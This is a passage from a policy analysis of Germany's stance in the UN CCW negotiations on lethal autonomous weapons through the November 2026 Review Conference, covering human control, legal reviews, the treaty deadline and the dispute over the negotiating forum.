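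The commander and the operators need training in what the munition can and cannot do. An operator who does not know that the munition confuses two similar radars, for example, cannot warn the commander. The December text also called for understandable interfaces and written procedures.

**Bias.** States should take measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets. In November 2024, Germany said it "very much welcomes" the GGE's discussions of bias, including gender bias, and wanted them to continue. In its April 2025 submission, it promised to keep assessing such risks and mentioned its funding for research at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

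For a munition that targets radars, the danger is bias from a signal library with many recordings of military radars and few of civilian ones. Gender bias hardly affects such a munition, but it could matter a great deal for a weapon that classifies people, for example if its makers trained it to treat every adult man as a likely fighter. The text also covers automation bias, so the commander should not approve a search area just because the planning software recommended it.

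**Responsibility and accountability.** If the munition hits the airport's radar, the people who planned and ordered the attack remain responsible for their decisions. The state must have a way to investigate the incident and respond. Investigators would need to know what the commander had been told about the airport and which signal the munition had matched. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. In its submission, Germany likewise listed human responsibility, as a means of ensuring accountability, among the principles it follows.

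Delegations disagreed about whether a commander must always apply all of these measures. The ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying. Canada, Czechia, France and South Korea thought the commander could leave out a measure if the context made it unnecessary.

### From the December text to the adopted report

The next table compares the December 2025 text with the drafting and the outcome in 2026.

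| Subject | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" in the adopted report |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must" by the last day of the talks |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on scale | The chair proposed its deletion, and Germany agreed |
| Perimeter and military objects | A separate restriction | Gone from the draft before the last session |
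| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not mentioned | Required in the July draft |

The requirement of predictability, reliability and traceability was added late. The ICRC noted that the July draft required all three, as well as explainability, and urged states to keep them. When in den Bosch summarised the adopted report for the committee preparing the Review Conference, he did not mention these qualities. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he spoke of a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

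That requirement covers much of what predictability was meant to achieve, because a commander cannot understand the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But it is a poor substitute for traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct why the munition selected the airport's radar. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress. Germany is still politically committed to traceability and reliability through NATO, but many CCW parties are not NATO members.

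The control paragraphs could also be read in competing ways. In den Bosch said they required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had suggested the reference to the law of armed conflict and had welcomed "control and human judgement" as closer to the group's earlier conclusions.

Türkiye put a narrower reading on record before the adoption. It said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of 4 September. It also applied its narrow reading of "must" to legal reviews.

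Germany could accept much of this. It did not want constant direct control either, and it regards a framework of human control as a condition of complying with IHL, so in its view a paragraph that only restates existing law can still contain a duty to keep control. Türkiye had told the GGE three days earlier that customary IHL contains no such duty. The adopted wording is compatible with both governments' views of the law.

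## The 2026 deadline and the question of a treaty

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 2026 deadline for concluding a legally binding instrument in his July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*. The instrument would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. In October 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to start negotiations on a new binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish them by 2026.

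Guterres proposed much the same two tiers as Germany, but he set a deadline of 2026 and wanted both tiers to be binding. The CCW's timetable did not fit that deadline, since the GGE had until November 2026 just to draft elements. A treaty by 2026 was possible only if the group finished early and the parties then negotiated it within about a year.

By August 2026, the deadline for concluding a treaty had become a deadline for starting negotiations on one. According to Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, a commentary for the German discussion group Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August. They warned that the world was dangerously close to letting machines select people as targets, and said that negotiations had to begin now. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, relayed the message to the Review Conference's preparatory committee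 on 7 September. She said the conference offered the "clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

### Three questions, and Germany's answers

Germany took a consistent position on the forum for negotiations, but not on whether to negotiate or whether the result must be legally binding. These are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A government can negotiate a political declaration, which is not legally binding. It can also favour a treaty while insisting on a forum where opponents of a treaty can block it.

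| Question | Germany's answer | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Should states negotiate? | Yes, in joint statements of September and November 2025 | In September 2026 it did not say whether the next mandate should be for negotiations |
| In which forum? | The CCW, in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | What to do if the CCW cannot agree |
| Must the result bind? | Yes for the ban, in May 2024; yes for a treaty covering both tiers, before the Review Conference of November 2026 | The joint statements of 2025 did not address it, and at the conference Germany was ready to accept less |

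Nor did Germany take up the Secretary-General's date in these statements. It agreed that the matter was urgent.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority, passed its first one on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Austria led the initiative, and Germany voted in favour. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Germany submitted its views in May 2024, and the UN published them with the other replies. In December 2024 Germany voted for a second resolution, which passed by 166 votes to 3 and set up informal consultations in New York. It also supported the 2025 resolution, which called on the CCW parties to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations.

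These votes show that Germany wanted progress, but not whether it wanted a binding instrument. None of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations, and a state could vote for all of them without deciding that question. Even so, opposition to them had grown to include the United States. Fersen, citing the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, reports that 163 states backed a call in the Assembly for an agreement from Geneva, while Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it.

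Germany treated the talks in New York as secondary to the GGE. In its November 2024 working paper, Germany (2024) called the GGE "the key international forum" and the CCW "uniquely suited for this difficult endeavour". It congratulated Austria on the broad support for that year's resolution, which it took as a sign that the international community wanted tangible results at last. But it thanked Austria and the co-sponsors for underlining the GGE's central role, and hoped that the coming meeting in New York would "complement" the group's work. Germany spoke at that meeting on 12 May 2025, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

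### The joint statement of 2025

Germany took its clearest step towards negotiations in September 2025, when it joined a statement that Brazil read out to the GGE. The states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They expected to resolve the remaining differences before the mandate ended, and wanted to settle anything still outstanding in the negotiations that followed. They were ready to move towards those negotiations "within the CCW" and invited all other parties to support them.

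The figure of 42 states refers to two slightly different groups, both of which included Germany. The September group had 39 parties and three observer states. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted nearly the same text as a working paper on behalf of 42 parties, and Kiribati and Thailand associated themselves with it as observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined since September, while Malawi and the observer Samoa were no longer listed.

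The working paper had little chance to persuade anyone at that year's annual meeting of the parties. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and delegations skipped the general debate.

The states did not call for a legally binding instrument in either version. They noted that the rolling text took account of the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, and they endorsed the urgency that the Secretary-General and the ICRC president had expressed. But they did not repeat the demand for a treaty or mention a 2026 deadline. This probably made the statement easier to sign for governments that had not settled on a legal form. Germany's signature therefore answered the first two questions but not the third.

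### The options paper and a "meaningful instrument"

The following year Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore submitted a working paper on how the CCW could continue its work on LAWS. Belgium soon afterwards proposed negotiating a treaty, but Singapore warned that a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" the world needed.

New Zealand's delegate said the paper contained "a wide range of possible options". Delegations at the preparatory committee singled out two of them:

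- **Continuing the existing mandate.** The GGE would go on discussing elements without authority to negotiate. Brazil rejected this option as "not an acceptable outcome", and New Zealand thought that another version of the same elements would be inadequate. Panama doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost. If the parties chose a similar mandate anyway, it wanted to cut the meetings to five days at most.
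- **Using Article 8 of the Convention.** Under this article any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference on it. Panama wanted to explore this route, by which a majority could begin negotiations over the objection of a single state. Finishing them would be harder, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

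Sixty-six parties were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, one more than the majority that Article 8 requires to convene a conference. Some of them may still be unwilling to force one on the United States and Russia.

Another possibility was a new mandate under which the experts could examine legal, operational and technical issues in more detail. Singapore's delegate mentioned this idea, which participants had raised at Belgium's side event on the way forward. The United States wanted a similar mandate that would last several years and include more sessions, subgroups on particular issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

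Germany helped put forward the options but did not publicly choose one at the committee. On 7 September its ambassador said Germany was looking forward to "moving on in this very important matter". The ambassador asked states to prioritise substance over procedure and announced that Germany would contribute 50,000 euros to help states with limited means attend CCW meetings.

A German delegate went into more detail the next day, according to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Germany would have liked additional elements in the GGE's report, but after "a few nights rest" it regarded the text as "an excellent result", given the differences between states and the many ways the process could have failed. The delegate also looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument" and called the CCW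 "the right place" for it.

A "meaningful instrument" could be a treaty with strict rules or a political declaration that the large military powers would sign. The phrase was weaker than the statement Germany had joined a year earlier, in which it declared itself ready for negotiations. One word missing from a short speech that consisted largely of thanks does not establish a change of policy, but other delegations used the word in similar speeches.

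France named negotiations as a possible next mandate but was willing to accept less. It therefore went further than Germany on whether to negotiate, but no further on whether the result should be legally binding. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument within the CCW, possibly combined with political commitments, and considered it insufficient merely to extend the old mandate.

### The proposal of October 2026

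In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). An expert group open to all would meet in Geneva for 25 days in 2027, compared with the GGE's ten days a year. It would hold three sessions and send a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven states did not propose any particular prohibitions, but the negotiators were to build on the elements agreed in September.

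Of the seven, only Belgium co-wrote the options paper. Germany, France and Singapore did not join, although Germany and France had both said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. The proposal therefore lacked the support of two of Europe's largest military powers. Germany may have had reasons other than opposition to the plan. It may have wanted to remain acceptable as a mediator, or thought that a text with no chance of consensus would only harden positions.

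Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for LAWS at the Review Conference, suggested a slower course in which states would draft a new protocol by 2028. Lena Rohrbach called the proposal promising in *Maschine am Abzug*, published on the day the conference opened.

### The Review Conference

When the conference began on 16 November 2026, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because it wanted to restrict the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers. Under the consensus rule, this blocked all formal talks, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa. Russia had already limited observers at the preparatory committee in September, letting them speak only if they avoided "politicized" statements and stressing that this would set no precedent for later meetings.

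The German position was now clearer than in September. Before the conference, according to the dpa report, the German government had supported a legally binding treaty covering both tiers. In May 2024 it had expressly asked only for the ban to be binding. During the conference, however, the German delegation made clear that it would accept less to avoid blocking a consensus.

That concession made some kind of agreement easier to reach, but it also gave opponents of a treaty less reason to compromise, because they knew Germany would not hold out for a binding text. Germany could reply that holding out would have achieved nothing, since the United States and Russia would not have yielded. The evidence from that week makes this plausible, but the delegation gave up its preference without getting a binding commitment in return.

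Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline does not show whether the count includes Germany, though Germany would qualify based on the position that dpa describes. Two other totals measure different things. More than 70 states are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and 130 countries, according to Løvold, have signalled support for a new treaty.

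The United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Israel, Belarus and the United Kingdom also had reservations about committing to a treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told dpa that Russia always got the role of the villain, while "some people" were hiding behind it.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks. According to dpa, government experts now have until 2028 to discuss further elements of an agreement and to propose whether it should later become a legally binding treaty. *The Science Diplomat*, in its November report, describes the task as drawing up the text of international rules, which sounds closer to negotiation. In both accounts, the parties left the agreement's legal force undecided.

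The 2023 mandate had also left the question open. The main change is that the experts must now make a proposal on it instead of avoiding it. The two-year limit also matters because the United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to *The Science Diplomat*. The seven states had asked for a draft protocol in 2027 but got neither the protocol nor the date.

### The argument over the forum

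Germany prefers the CCW mainly because its members include military powers. Rules that those powers rejected would not cover many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because several parallel processes could deepen the divisions between states.

Germany has a military interest in this argument too. A treaty that bound Germany and its neighbours but not Russia would restrict only one side in a European war. This concern matters mainly for the regulated tier, which includes weapons that the Bundeswehr might want. The ban is less of a concern because Germany already considers weapons beyond all human control unlawful and would give up nothing by promising not to build them.

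The objection is that membership achieves little if the members can refuse every rule. Rohrbach pointed out that years of non-binding talks had not persuaded the United States, Russia, China or Israel to support an international ban. She feared that time might run out if the states that favoured a ban did not turn the talks into real negotiations that week. Russia then refused to adopt the agenda, which showed that one party could hold up even the discussion. Looking ahead to 2026, Stop Killer Robots had argued that a binding treaty mattered more than where states negotiated it, and that governments should consider all their options.

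Two earlier treaties support this view. States negotiated the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outside the CCW, after efforts inside it fell short. Germany joined both, and on 7 September 2026 its ambassador called them, together with the CCW, "indispensable pillars" of humanitarian arms control. Germany therefore does not object in principle to negotiating outside the CCW when talks there fail.

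But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of these treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left the mine ban, citing the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons may meet even more resistance, because mines were an old and fairly cheap weapon, whereas armies expect autonomy to give them an advantage in future. Even so, a treaty among willing states could set common definitions and put pressure on suppliers, which the CCW has not managed to do in binding form.

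German campaigners strongly criticised the November result. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) that civilians would remain defenceless against fast-developing military technology if the conference took no firm action. Thomas Küchenmeister of Facing Finance, who speaks for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, told dpa that the new mandate was "wachsweich" (soft as wax). He saw no ambition in it to agree a binding ban on autonomous weapons soon or to regulate them comprehensively, and said that the arms race would continue unchecked.

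One reply is that such criticism measures success too narrowly. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate can hide points on which states already agree and steps they could take without a treaty. The September 2026 consensus on the characterisation of LAWS is a later example of such agreement, although agreeing on a definition does not restrain anyone until states attach a rule to it. The article concedes that a less polarised debate might also reveal more disagreement than people expected.

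Fersen criticised the content of the German position rather than the forum. In his view, the two-tier model that Germany and France support leaves a wide gap for systems that propose targets, sort them and set the pace while a person still formally approves each attack. He doubts that a soldier who confirms suggestions every few seconds is still making life-and-death decisions. Küchenmeister made a similar point about soldiers who have only seconds to check whether a proposed attack complies with IHL.

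Neither changing the forum nor adopting a stricter ban on LAWS would solve the serious problem of systems that wait for a person to approve each target. Such systems fall outside the characterisation of LAWS that all parties accepted, because a human intervenes before the attack. Germany could answer that its demand for human control applies to every weapon, and that merely pressing a button is not control. To turn that answer into a rule, it would have to propose limits on targeting software as well as on weapons.

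In its statements since 2024, Germany has not said whether it would join treaty talks outside the CCW if the experts cannot agree by 2028. States that oppose a treaty can therefore expect Germany to keep negotiating only within the CCW, however long they refuse one.
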